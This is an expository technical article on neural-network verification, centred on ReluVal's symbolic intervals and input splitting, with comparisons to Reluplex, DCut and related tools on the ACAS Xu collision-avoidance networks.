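# Searching the input space in neural-network verification: ReluVal, Fast-Lin, Neurify and their successors

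## The verification question and the three ways of attacking it

Neural-network verification is the task of proving that a trained network has a stated property for every input in a given region, or of finding an input in that region for which the property fails. It matters for networks used in tasks such as collision avoidance or vehicle control, where a single wrong output can cause an accident. Ordinary testing checks a finite number of inputs, but a region of real-valued inputs contains infinitely many, so a network that passes every test can still fail on an untested input.

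Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of the first generation of methods, write the question as an implication. Let f be the function that the network computes, X the set of allowed inputs and Y the set of allowed outputs. The property holds if, for every x,

```
x ∈ X  ⇒  f(x) ∈ Y
```

X is usually an input box, which gives each input its own interval, and Y is usually a set of linear inequalities on the outputs. For example, an image classifier computes a score for each label and picks the label with the highest score. We can check whether small changes to a photograph can alter its label by letting X contain every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most ε, and letting Y contain every output in which the original label's score exceeds all the others. Several inequalities of the form "this quantity is at most d"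 can be reduced to one by adding a layer at the end of the network that computes the largest amount by which any quantity exceeds its limit. The property then holds exactly when that number never rises above zero.

### ReLU networks and the three answers

A ReLU network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming vector z by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of biases b, and applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, to every entry of the result:

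```
ẑ = W·z + b
output of the layer = ReLU(ẑ),   where ReLU(t) = max(0, t)
```

The last layer usually omits the ReLU. Each entry of ẑ belongs to one neuron, which is active if the entry is positive and passes it on unchanged. Otherwise the neuron is inactive and outputs 0. Once we fix which neurons are active, every layer is linear, and so is the whole network. The function f therefore consists of linear pieces that meet along creases, and the difficulty of verification comes from the number of pieces. A neuron whose ẑ keeps one sign throughout X adds no crease there. A neuron whose ẑ can be negative or positive within X is *unstable*, and only unstable neurons add to the difficulty.

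A verifier can return "holds", "violated" or "unknown". Tools developed from logic solvers print UNSAT for "holds" and SAT for "violated", because they search for an input that satisfies the negation of the property.

A single counterexample is enough to show that a property is violated. A counterexample is a concrete input inside the allowed region for which the network breaks the property, and anyone can check it by running the network once. No number of runs is enough to show that the property holds. Earlier certification work on an aircraft collision-avoidance system included 1.5 million simulated encounters, and Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, judged this insufficient to prove that a neural-network version of the system has no faults.

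The rules of the field's annual competition, VNN-COMP, reflect the difference. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains that when two tools disagree, the organisers accept the claim of a violation only if the tool making it supplies a valid counterexample. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer of either kind and loses 150 for a wrong one.

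One entry in that competition, SobolBox, relies on sampling alone. It spreads points over the input region, searches locally from the most promising ones for the largest and smallest outputs, and reports "holds" if the range it has found excludes a violation. The network may produce outputs outside that range at inputs the sampling missed, so the tool's own description calls these answers high-confidence but unsound. A proof needs a set of outputs that is certain to contain everything the network can produce, even if the set also includes outputs it can't.

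A verifier is *sound* if it reports "holds" only when the property holds. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always returns a correct "holds" or "violated" and never "unknown". Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. Completeness takes a lot of computation, and many tools give it up for speed. These tools compute a larger set that contains the reachable set, which is the set of all outputs the network can produce from X. If the larger set fits inside Y, then so does the reachable set, and "holds" is a safe answer. If part of the larger set lies outside Y, the property may or may not hold, because that part may contain no real output.

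### Interval arithmetic and what it loses

The simplest way to compute such a larger set is interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper bound for each neuron through the network. Suppose a neuron has bias b and weights wₖ, and its k-th input lies between lₖ and uₖ. Its smallest possible value before the ReLU pairs each positive weight with the lower end of the interval and each negative weight with the upper end. Its largest possible value does the reverse:

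```
lower = b + Σ wₖ·lₖ (over wₖ > 0) + Σ wₖ·uₖ (over wₖ < 0)
upper = b + Σ wₖ·uₖ (over wₖ > 0) + Σ wₖ·lₖ (over wₖ < 0)
```

ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both ends of an interval gives the bounds after activation. For example, [−2, 3] becomes [0, 3]. Passing the bounds through the network once takes roughly twice the arithmetic of an ordinary run.

These bounds are always correct but often far too wide. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the verifier ReluVal, gives a minimal example. One neuron computes 2x, another computes −x, and the output adds them. For x in [0, 1] the output equals x, so its true range is [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic adds [0, 2] to [−1, 0] and gets [−1, 2]. An output of 2 would require x = 1 in the first neuron and x = 0 in the second. This error, called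 the *dependency problem*, occurs because the calculation keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron and doesn't record that both neurons depend on the same x.

A slightly larger network in the same paper takes the distance x to an intruding aircraft, in [4, 6], and the intruder's angle of approach y, in [1, 5], and outputs a steering angle that must not exceed 20. Its hidden neurons compute 2x + 3y and x + y, and the output is the first minus the second. Their intervals are [11, 27] and [5, 11], so the upper bound on the output is 27 − 5 = 22. This does not prove the property, even though the output equals x + 2y and never exceeds 16. Splitting the angle's interval at 3 and bounding the two halves separately gives output intervals of [2, 16] and [6, 20], which are just tight enough for a proof. Splitting a region tightens the bounds because narrower input intervals limit how much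 the values assumed for the same input can differ between neurons.

The same loss appears in a network with one input and two hidden neurons:

```
f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),   X = [−1, 1]
```

The sum equals |x|, so its true range on X is [0, 1]. The property "the output is at most 1.1" is therefore true, while "the output is at most 0.9" is false, with counterexamples wherever |x| > 0.9, a tenth of the input box. Interval arithmetic gives [0, 1] for each neuron and [0, 2] for the sum. It gets the upper bound of 2 by adding the neurons' maximums, even though one neuron reaches 1 only at x = 1 and the other only at x = −1. Because 2 exceeds both limits, this bound doesn't establish whether either property is true.

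### Searching over neuron states

An exact method has to deal with the linear pieces themselves. Reluplex does this by extending the simplex algorithm, a standard procedure that finds a solution to a system of linear equations and inequalities or shows that none exists. It represents each ReLU neuron by two variables, its values before and after the ReLU, and at first allows them to violate the ReLU relation. It then repairs variables that are out of bounds and pairs that do not match. When it has worked on the same pair five times, it *splits* on that neuron. One branch of the search assumes the neuron is active and the other assumes it is inactive, so the neuron is linear in each branch. Bounds tighten during the search, which often fixes further neurons without a split. In the worst case, the search must split on all n unstable neurons and solve 2ⁿ linear problems. In practice, Katz and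 colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the neurons made splits on the rest unnecessary.

On [−1, 1] the |x| network has two unstable neurons, so there are four combinations of states. Only two of them matter, since the neurons are never both active and are both inactive only at x = 0. Katz and colleagues use the same equations in a worked example, where x is between 0 and 1 and the question is whether the output can lie between 0.5 and 1. Reluplex finds the solution x = 0.5 through repairs, without splitting.

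Every algorithm for this problem probably takes exponential time in the worst case. Katz and colleagues argued that deciding whether a violating input exists is *NP-complete*, meaning that a proposed solution is quick to check and that the problem is at least as hard as 3-SAT, for which nobody knows a fast algorithm. 3-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses with three terms each. They translate a 3-SAT formula into a network whose inputs stand for the truth values. The translation needs a small sub-network that forces each input to lie close to 0 or 1.

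Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found that the original sub-network does no such thing: for any tolerance up to one half, every input between 0 and 1 passes its check. Their replacement is

```
ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½  =  |x − ½| − ½
```

which equals zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. It is the |x| network, shifted. Two ReLUs are enough to make a continuous input behave like a bit. Sälzer and Lange also filled a gap in the other half of the argument. Katz and colleagues had not shown that, whenever a violating input exists, one exists that a computer can write down in reasonable space. With both repairs the result stands, and it covers even networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

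The hardness comes from the ReLUs. Sälzer and Lange show that verification can be done in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, since a program can go through every combination of their states and solve a linear problem for each. Ladner and colleagues describe ReluSplitter, which generates test problems by rewriting a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable neurons. This makes the property harder to verify.

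Having few inputs helps too, up to a point. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) show that a network with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n neurons per hidden layer has a number of linear pieces that grows at most like n^((ℓ−1)d). For a fixed number of inputs and layers, enumerating the pieces therefore takes polynomial time, though the exponent soon becomes too large for this to be practical. They also prove that enumeration is essentially the best possible general method under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a common assumption that 3-SAT requires exponential time.

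So far the question has been whether a violation exists. The opposite question, whether every output lies in Y, is coNP-hard, and *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves this even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Unless NP = coNP, which most theorists doubt, some true properties have no short proof. For such properties, a verifier that answers "holds" must work through a very long list of cases, however it chooses them.

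### Reachability, optimization and search

Liu and colleagues classify verification methods by their use of reachability, optimization and search. Reachability methods propagate the whole input set through the network layer by layer. Optimization methods treat the network as a set of constraints and look for a violation of the property being verified, or for a bound on the worst violation. Search methods look for a counterexample case by case, and nearly always use reachability or optimization to decide which cases to examine.

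| Group | What the method does | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | Computes the reachable set, or a set that contains it | ExactReach, Ai2, MaxSens |
| Optimization | Encodes or relaxes the network as an optimization problem | NSVerify, MIPVerify, Duality, ConvDual, Certify |
| Search and reachability | Bounds the outputs and uses the bounds to steer a search | ReluVal, Neurify, Fast-Lin, Fast-Lip, CROWN, nnenum, VeriNet, DLV |
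| Search and optimization | Divides the problem into cases and solves a constraint problem in each | Reluplex, Marabou, Planet, Sherlock, Venus, PeregriNN, BaB |

Unlike the other search-and-reachability tools, DLV searches for counterexamples inside the hidden layers, and its original version is complete but sound only under an assumption about its search tree.

Reluplex and MIPVerify are *complete solvers* in the sense that they pass the exact network, with every ReLU intact, to a general solving procedure. Reluplex uses an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver, which combines logical case analysis with arithmetic. MIPVerify uses a mixed-integer solver, which handles linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. ReluVal and its relatives avoid or postpone this step, working for as long as they can with bounds that are quick to compute.

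The groups overlap. BaB is classed under optimization, yet it cuts the input box in half just as ReluVal does. Fast-Lin is grouped with ReluVal but does not divide the region. Instead, it uses binary search to find the largest *certified radius* it can, which is a distance from a given input within which it can prove the property. Newer tools combine methods from different groups. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, runs bound propagation and case splitting on a GPU and also calls a mixed-integer solver on smaller networks. The grouping is most useful for showing where most of each tool's computation goes.

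### The shared loop

Most of the search-and-reachability tools run some version of one loop, an instance of the general scheme that computer scientists call *branch and bound*:

```
regions ← [X]
while regions is not empty:
    if time is up: return "unknown"
    B ← take one region from regions
    R ← guaranteed bounds on f over B
    if R lies inside Y:
        continue                        (proved on B)
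    x ← a test point in B
    if f(x) is not in Y:
        return "violated", with x
    split B into smaller regions and add them to regions
return "holds"
```

The loop returns "violated" only after running the real network on a real input that violates the property, so the input serves as a counterexample. It returns "holds" only when the list is empty, and by then the regions with successful bounds cover all of X. A badly chosen test point or split wastes time but cannot produce a wrong answer, provided the arithmetic is exact. Completeness depends on whether splitting eventually makes the bounds tight enough, or the test points good enough, to decide every remaining region.

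In the first round on the |x| network, the output bounds are [0, 2]. The upper bound is above both 1.1 and 0.9, so it proves neither property. The obvious test point is the middle of the box, x = 0, where the output is 0 and violates neither property. The loop therefore has to split for both properties, and it does the same work in this round whether the property is true or false. The tools differ in how they compute R, how they choose x, and whether they split the input box or the states of an unstable neuron.

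A verifier can also stop after one round. Konstantin Kaulen entered such a tool, SuperSimple, as a baseline in the 2026 competition, where it came ninth of thirteen. It first looks for a counterexample by following gradients (the directions in which the output changes fastest), then computes bounds, and returns "unknown" if neither step succeeds.

### ACAS Xu

Much of the evidence about these tools comes from one set of small networks, built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that advises unmanned aircraft to turn or to carry on. Its developers had stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was worryingly large for certified aircraft hardware, so they explored replacing it with neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical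 separation.

Each network has five inputs: the distance to the intruder, the angle at which it appears, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs each, 300 in total. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. The third is that "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score when an intruder is straight ahead and closing in. It covers intruders between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians of dead ahead, and heading almost directly towards the aircraft, with both flying at more than about 960 feet per second. These conditions form the input box X, and the condition on the scores defines Y. Reluplex proved the property on all 42 networks to which it applies.

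A "violated" answer takes more interpretation, because the property itself may be too strict. The second property requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex correctly found counterexamples on 35 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour later turned out to be acceptable, since the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice.

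The competition version of the set tests the first four properties on all 45 networks and each of the other six on one network, for a total of 186 instances. Reluplex's original running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), tools typically needed seconds or tens of seconds per instance. The set was still in the main track in 2026, with a limit of 116 seconds per instance, even though its networks are small. Each has about 13,000 parameters, compared with 138 million for the largest image classifier in the competition.

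ACAS Xu suits methods that split the input box partly because its networks are small, but also because they have only five inputs. Halving each input's interval once produces 32 boxes. Doing the same for a greyscale image of 784 pixels produces 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, a number with 237 digits.

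## ReluVal: cutting the input box in half

ReluVal, which Wang and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2018, follows the shared loop closely. When it has to split a box, it cuts the box in half along one input. The program is about 3,000 lines of C and never calls a solver. It improves on interval arithmetic with plain halving by bounding each neuron with linear equations in the inputs instead of two numbers, and by using gradients to decide which input to cut.

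### Bounds as equations

For every neuron, ReluVal keeps a lower equation and an upper equation, both linear in the network's inputs. The neuron's value lies between the two for every input in the box. Wang and colleagues call such a pair a *symbolic interval*. In the first layer, both equations are simply the neuron's weighted sum. In later layers, a neuron with bias b and weights wₖ gets its equations from those of the neurons that feed it:

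```
upper(x) = b + Σ wₖ·upperₖ(x) (over wₖ > 0) + Σ wₖ·lowerₖ(x) (over wₖ < 0)
lower(x) = b + Σ wₖ·lowerₖ(x) (over wₖ > 0) + Σ wₖ·upperₖ(x) (over wₖ < 0)
```

A negative weight swaps the two, as in interval arithmetic. With equations, however, terms in the same input can cancel.

They do so in the steering example, where x lies in [4, 6], y lies in [1, 5], and the output is (2x + 3y) − (x + y). Both hidden neurons are positive throughout the box, so their equations pass through the ReLUs unchanged. The output's weights are 1 and −1, and its two equations coincide:

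```
upper = lower = (2x + 3y) − (x + y) = x + 2y
```

ReluVal turns the equation into numbers only at this point, by setting each input to whichever end of its interval makes the result smallest or largest. This gives [4 + 2·1, 6 + 2·5] = [6, 16], which is the exact range. Interval arithmetic gives [0, 22] on the whole box and [2, 20] after halving y, so one symbolic pass produces a tighter range here than two numerical passes. Across their evaluation, Wang and colleagues found that symbolic intervals removed 85.67% of the overestimate.

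Equations take more memory and arithmetic than numerical bounds. In a network with d inputs, each neuron needs 2(d + 1) coefficients instead of two numbers. That is 12 coefficients for ACAS Xu and 1,570 for a 784-pixel image.

ReLU is not linear, so the equations cannot always survive it. Liu and colleagues set out the rules that ReluVal applies, according to the values the two equations can take within the box:

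| Before the ReLU | Lower equation afterwards | Upper equation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Lower equation never negative (active) | unchanged | unchanged |
| Upper equation never positive (inactive) | 0 | 0 |
| Unstable, but upper equation never negative | 0 | unchanged |
| Unstable, and upper equation can be negative | 0 | a constant, its largest value |

For example, if x lies in [0, 1] and a neuron has the lower equation x − 2 and the upper equation x + 1, ReluVal replaces the lower one with 0 and keeps the upper one. It can keep only the upper equation from the second hidden layer on. In the first layer the two equations are identical, so the upper equation of an unstable neuron can also be negative, and ReluVal replaces both with constants.

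The resulting output range always contains the reachable set, and ReluVal rounds each bound outward to allow for floating-point error. The range is never wider than the one from interval arithmetic, but it may be just as wide. On the |x| network with X = [−1, 1], both neurons are unstable and in the first layer. Their upper equations, x and −x, each become the constant 1, so the output range is [0, 2], the same as with interval arithmetic.

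Constants also discard information that later layers could have used. Let v = ReLU(x) for x in [−1, 1], and suppose the next layer computes 2v and v, and the output is 2v − v. The output equals v, so it lies in [0, 1]. Because ReluVal keeps only the bounds 0 and 1 for v, the dependency problem now arises at a hidden neuron instead of at the input, and ReluVal bounds the output by 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2.

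Kern, Kleine Büning and Sinz (2022), in *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification*, repair this by treating some unstable neurons as additional inputs. If v is its own variable, 2v − v simplifies to v and the bounds are exact. Their tool, DPNeurifyFV, splits the input box as ReluVal does but relaxes unstable neurons with sloping lines instead of constants. They ran it on the 180 instances of the first four ACAS Xu properties, with one thread and a limit of 60 seconds per instance. It solved 178 instances in a total of 53 seconds. Without the additional variables, it solved 169 in 1,391 seconds. Removing any other part of the tool reduced performance less.

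Adding more variables does not always help, because if a whole layer consists of new variables, the original inputs disappear from the equations and can no longer cancel. Kern and colleagues therefore allowed at most 20 new variables in total, and in each layer used them for at most half of the neurons that are not inactive.

### Which input to cut

When the bounds don't prove the property, ReluVal runs the network at the centre of the box. Wang and colleagues describe this step as sampling a few points, but Liu and colleagues note that the original program checks only the centre. If the centre is not a counterexample, ReluVal chooses which input to cut.

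ReluVal chooses which input to split based on how strongly the output can respond to each one. The slope of a ReLU is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is inactive. Using the results of the forward pass, ReluVal assigns the slope interval [1, 1] to active neurons, [0, 0] to inactive ones and [0, 1] to unstable ones. It then multiplies these intervals by the weights, working back from the last layer to the first. This gives each input a *gradient interval* containing every slope the output can have with respect to that input anywhere in the box.

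The *smear score* of input j combines this slope with the width w(Xⱼ) of the input's interval:

```
Sⱼ = max over outputs i of |Jᵢⱼ| · w(Xⱼ)
```

Here |Jᵢⱼ| is the largest absolute value in the gradient interval of output i with respect to input j. ReluVal halves the interval of the input with the highest score. In the steering example, the slopes are 1 for x and 2 for y, and the intervals have widths 2 and 4. The scores are therefore 2 and 8, so ReluVal would cut y. With plain interval arithmetic, that one cut is enough, because it brings the upper bound down to the limit of 20. Halving x instead gives output ranges of [1, 20] and [2, 21], and the second exceeds the limit.

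The pseudocode in Wang and colleagues' paper differs from the formula because it multiplies the width by only the upper end of the gradient interval. An input whose slope lies in [−5, 0.1] would then score close to zero, even though the output may depend on it heavily. Liu and colleagues' implementation uses absolute values but adds the scores over all outputs instead of taking the largest. These differences affect the number of boxes but not the soundness of the answer.

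A high smear score doesn't guarantee that a cut will help. *ReluDiff* (2020), which introduced a method for comparing two similar networks, gives an example that amounts to

```
f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(5x₁) + ReLU(2x₂) − ReLU(x₂),   x₁ in [1, 3],  x₂ in [−1, 1]
```

The initial bounds are [4, 17]. Halving x₁ gives [4, 12] and [9, 17], which together still cover the same range. Halving x₂ would make both unstable neurons stable and give the exact ranges [5, 15] and [5, 16]. But the smear score is 5 · 2 = 10 for x₁ and only 2 · 2 = 4 for x₂, whose slope lies in [−1, 2]. x₁ scores higher because the output depends on it strongly, but that dependence is already linear and causes no error.

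Kern and colleagues object in general terms that neither an input's slope nor its width shows how much of the overestimate that input causes. Their replacement rule scores each input using only the unstable neurons. For each of these neurons, it adds the absolute values of the input's coefficients in the neuron's lower and upper equations, multiplied by half the input's width. In the example above, x₁ appears in neither unstable neuron and scores 0, while x₂ scores 6. When Kern and colleagues removed this rule from DPNeurifyFV, the total time on ACAS Xu rose from 53 to 346 seconds and one more instance remained unsolved.

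### The monotonicity shortcut

ReluVal also uses gradient intervals to find inputs it never has to cut. If an input's gradient interval contains only positive or only negative slopes, the output always rises or always falls as that input increases, so the largest and smallest outputs occur at the ends of the input's range. ReluVal then replaces the range with its two end values. In the *ReluDiff* example, the slope for x₁ is always 5, so this shortcut makes up for the poor smear score by leaving x₂ as the only input to cut.

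The |x| network shows how much the shortcut can help in finding a counterexample. Take the false property "the output is at most 0.9", and suppose first that ReluVal tests midpoints only. Following the right-hand half after each cut gives

| Cuts so far | Box | Midpoint | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [−1, 1] | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | [0, 1] | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | [0.5, 1] | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | [0.75, 1] | 0.875 | 0.875 |
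| 4 | [0.875, 1] | 0.9375 | 0.9375 |

The midpoint test succeeds only at depth four, with x = 0.9375, because the violations lie at the edge of the box and midpoints approach an edge slowly. With the monotonicity check, ReluVal needs only one cut. On [0, 1] one neuron is active and the other inactive, so the slope is exactly 1. ReluVal then evaluates the network at both ends of the interval and finds a counterexample at x = 1, where the output is 1. For the true property "the output is at most 1.1", the same cut gives an output range of [0, 1] on both halves, which completes the proof.

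The argument about end values applies to one limit on one quantity, and it can fail when a violation requires several conditions at once. Suppose a network takes x in [0, 1] and outputs x − 0.3 and 0.7 − x, and an input is unsafe if both outputs are positive. Each output is monotone and neither end of the interval is unsafe, but x = 0.5 is. The third ACAS Xu property has this form, since a violation requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be below each of the four other scores. Checking the ends is then conclusive only if the check considers all four differences together.

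Kern and colleagues also found a better test point than the midpoint. To compute the upper bound on the output, a verifier already sets each input to the end of its interval that maximises the upper equation. They run the real network on that input, which requires no extra bounding work. On [0, 1] in the |x| network, the upper equation is x, so this method also finds x = 1 after one cut. On the 45 violated ACAS Xu instances, it reduced DPNeurifyFV's total time from 25.8 seconds with midpoints to 12.8 seconds.

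### How many boxes a proof can need

Wang and colleagues prove that repeated cutting makes the overestimate as small as one likes. Let w(X) be the width of the input box, and let L be a constant such that the computed output range over any smaller box is at most L times as wide as that box. Cut every input's interval into N equal parts, bound each piece separately, and take the union of the results. The width of this union exceeds the width of the true output range by at most

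```
2L · w(X) / N
```

Doubling N therefore halves the guaranteed error. The formula that accompanies this result makes the method look much cheaper than it is, because it takes the union over only N boxes:

```
F(X₁,ᵢ, X₂,ᵢ, …, X_d,ᵢ)   for i = 1, …, N
```

The index i is the same for every input, so these boxes lie along a diagonal of the input region. With two inputs and N = 2, they are the lower-left and upper-right quarters of a rectangle, so they miss the other half. Covering the whole region requires every combination of parts, or N^d boxes for d inputs. The error bound holds for the union of all N^d boxes.

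We would need 10⁵ = 100,000 boxes to reduce the guaranteed error tenfold on ACAS Xu, which has five inputs. The ten boxes along the diagonal would cover only a ten-thousandth of the region. For an image with 784 pixels, the same improvement would take 10⁷⁸⁴ boxes.

ReluVal usually needs far fewer boxes than even cutting would. It discards a box as soon as the bounds prove the property there, and it may never cut an input that has little influence. The error bound can also be much larger than the actual error. On the |x| network, L = 1 and w(X) = 2, so the formula allows an error of 2 when N = 2, but the actual error is zero because the cut happens to fall on the crease at x = 0.

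An error that approaches zero may never reach it, and this affects whether ReluVal is complete. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes it as a complete method, whereas Kern and colleagues say that their own input-splitting tool is not complete. A small network shows where the difficulty lies:

```
f(x) = ReLU(x − ⅓) − ReLU(⅓ − x) − ReLU(x) + ⅓,   X = [0, 1]
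```

The terms cancel and the output is always 0, so the property "the output is at most 0" is true. But on any box with ⅓ in its interior, ReluVal's upper bound equals the width of the box. Repeated halving never puts a cut exactly at ⅓, so one such box always remains. The gradient interval there is [−1, 1], which rules out the monotonicity shortcut, and the search continues until it reaches its preset limit. If the property allowed outputs up to 0.01, seven halvings would be enough. With exact arithmetic and no time limit, ReluVal can prove properties that hold by some margin. It can also disprove false ones if it keeps cutting every input, because a violation of a strict limit extends over a small region that some midpoint will eventually hit.

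### Cutting at an angle and trimming the box

Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, trace much of ReluVal's work to the direction of its cuts. Consider a network that computes the larger of two inputs, each between 0 and 1:

```
max(x, y) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x)
```

The second neuron's crease is the line y = x. Cutting the range of x or y always leaves a box at the corner (1, 1) that the crease crosses, and the upper bound on the output there stays slightly above 1. Cutting along y = x makes the second neuron stable on both sides, which proves that the output is at most 1.

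Their tool, DCut, chooses an unstable neuron and uses its equations to place such a sloping cut. It analysed fewer sub-problems than ReluVal on 93.53% of the ACAS Xu instances. On one instance of property 1, ReluVal proved the property separately on 621,592 boxes, while DCut did so on 17,532 regions. On one instance of property 3, the counts were 33,000 and 64. ReluVal's successful proofs were concentrated at certain depths of the search. Hjort and Rezine think this suggests that many of the cuts between those depths achieved little.

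DCut was nevertheless faster on only 11.58% of the instances. Each sloping cut requires a linear program to find the limits of the new regions, while ReluVal's cuts take almost no computation. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the cuts' direction, because DCut uses a tighter relaxation of unstable neurons than ReluVal and keeps bounds from earlier rounds.

A verifier can also discard part of a box without cutting it. Suppose the limit in the steering example were 14 instead of 20. The upper equation is x + 2y, so any violation must satisfy x + 2y > 14. Since x is at most 6, y must exceed 4. The interval for y shrinks from [1, 5] to [4, 5], and the verifier can discard three quarters of the box. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to every input in turn, using an explicit formula that takes time proportional to the number of inputs.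 Together with a more precise variant, this technique reduced the number of sub-problems by up to 96% on some benchmarks. It is now part of α,β-CROWN.

None of these refinements removes the dependence on the number of inputs. The alternative is to split on neuron states, as Reluplex does. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which studies neural networks that control physical systems, presents both kinds of split.

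### ReluVal against Reluplex

Wang and colleagues compared ReluVal with Reluplex on the ten ACAS Xu properties from Katz and colleagues and on five new ones, numbered 11 to 15. The times below are in seconds, and ">" marks properties on which Reluplex timed out.

| Property | Networks | Reluplex | ReluVal | Speed-up |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 45 | >443,561 | 14,603 | >30 |
| 2 | 34 | 123,420 | 117,243 | 1 |
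| 3 | 42 | 35,040 | 19,019 | 2 |
| 4 | 42 | 13,920 | 442 | 32 |
| 5 | 1 | 23,213 | 217 | 107 |
| 6 | 1 | 220,331 | 47 | 4,729 |
| 7 | 1 | >86,400 | 9,240 | >9 |
| 8 | 1 | 43,200 | 40 | 1,069 |
| 9 | 1 | 116,442 | 15,640 | 7 |
| 10 | 1 | 23,683 | 11 | 2,165 |
| 11 | 1 | 4,395 | 28 | 158 |
| 12 | 1 | 2,556 | 0.104 | 24,580 |
| 13 | 1 | >172,800 | 148 | >1,166 |
| 14 | 2 | >172,811 | 289 | >598 |
| 15 | 2 | 31,328 | 877 | 36 |

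The paper's abstract reports an average speed-up of 200 times, but no usual average of the last column gives 200. The arithmetic mean is about 2,300, mostly because of property 12. The median is 107 and the geometric mean about 120. Dividing Reluplex's total time by ReluVal's gives only 8.5, because property 2 accounts for two thirds of ReluVal's total and shows almost no gain. All of these figures would be the same or higher if Reluplex had run to completion.

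The speed-up also depends heavily on the property. The median is about 31 on the ten properties that Katz and colleagues had published and 598 on the five that Wang and colleagues added. ReluVal was at least as fast on every property, but a single average is of little use in predicting how much faster it will be on another.

The comparison with Reluplex only partly controls for hardware. ReluVal can analyse separate boxes on separate processor cores, and it moves work between cores when one part of the search tree turns out deeper than the rest. The abstract mentions a machine with 8 cores, while the description of the implementation specifies 16. Wang and colleagues describe solvers such as Reluplex as hard to run in parallel. If Reluplex used one core and ReluVal kept eight busy, ReluVal used more total processor time than Reluplex on properties 2, 3 and 9. It would still have finished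 sooner, but part of the speed-up would come from the extra cores rather than the algorithm.

Reluplex hit a one-day time limit on property 7 and a two-day limit on property 13, so those two speed-ups partly depend on the limits Wang and colleagues chose. Its time on property 8, 43,200.01 seconds, is almost exactly twelve hours and looks like another time limit, although the table doesn't mark it as one. For property 2, Wang and colleagues left out two networks on which rounding errors had led Reluplex to report false counterexamples.

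### Which parts of ReluVal matter

Wang and colleagues found that symbolic intervals reduced the average depth of the search by 49.28% and the running time by 99.99%, compared with interval arithmetic and halving. A search half as deep can take far less time because the number of boxes can double with every level. A full search tree of depth 20 ends in about a million boxes, compared with about a thousand at depth 10.

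Choosing which input to cut by smear score, instead of in a fixed order, reduced the average depth by 10.85% and the running time by up to 96.04%, a speedup of about 25 times. The monotonicity shortcut reduced depth by only 0.497% and time by 16.91%. On |x| it replaced four cuts with one, but ACAS Xu networks have far more ReLUs. In a large box many of them are unstable, which widens the gradient intervals until they contain zero, so the shortcut applies only after many cuts have made the box small.

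### Finding counterexamples and mapping unsafe regions

A separate experiment tested ReluVal as a way of finding violations. Wang and colleagues took 40 ACAS Xu cases in which the property is false and compared ReluVal with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which starts from a given input and follows gradients towards a violation. The attack's success depended on the number of random starting points:

| Starting points | Violated cases found by the attack | Found by ReluVal |
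|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 6 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| 20 | 10 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| 30 | 17 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| 40 | 21 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| 50 | 24 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

ReluVal's perfect score is less informative than the attack's failures. A case is listed as violated only after some tool has found a counterexample, so the test cannot reveal violations that every tool missed. The attack was still improving at 50 starting points, and more would probably have found further cases. But even with 50, it missed 16 of 40 networks that had a violation, which shows that a failed attack is weak evidence of safety.

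ReluVal can also continue after the first counterexample and sort the whole input region into safe and unsafe parts. In one test, Wang and colleagues fixed four of the five ACAS Xu inputs and let the distance to the intruder vary from 400 to 10,000 feet. The network was supposed to advise a strong right turn throughout. ReluVal divided the range into 262,144 sub-boxes, each about 0.04 feet long, and proved 163,915 of them safe, covering distances up to 6,402.36 feet. Beyond that point, nearly every sub-box contained a counterexample, and ReluVal left one undecided.

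This is more useful to a designer than one counterexample, because it shows where the network can be trusted and where another system should take over. An "unsafe" sub-box may still contain safe inputs, but the sub-boxes are small enough that this hardly matters. Two similar tests varied an angle instead of the distance and needed 32,768 sub-boxes each. In one of them, the unsafe inputs formed two intervals, [−0.2, −0.186] and [−0.103, 0] radians, separated by a safe gap. A search for a single violation would not have revealed that gap.

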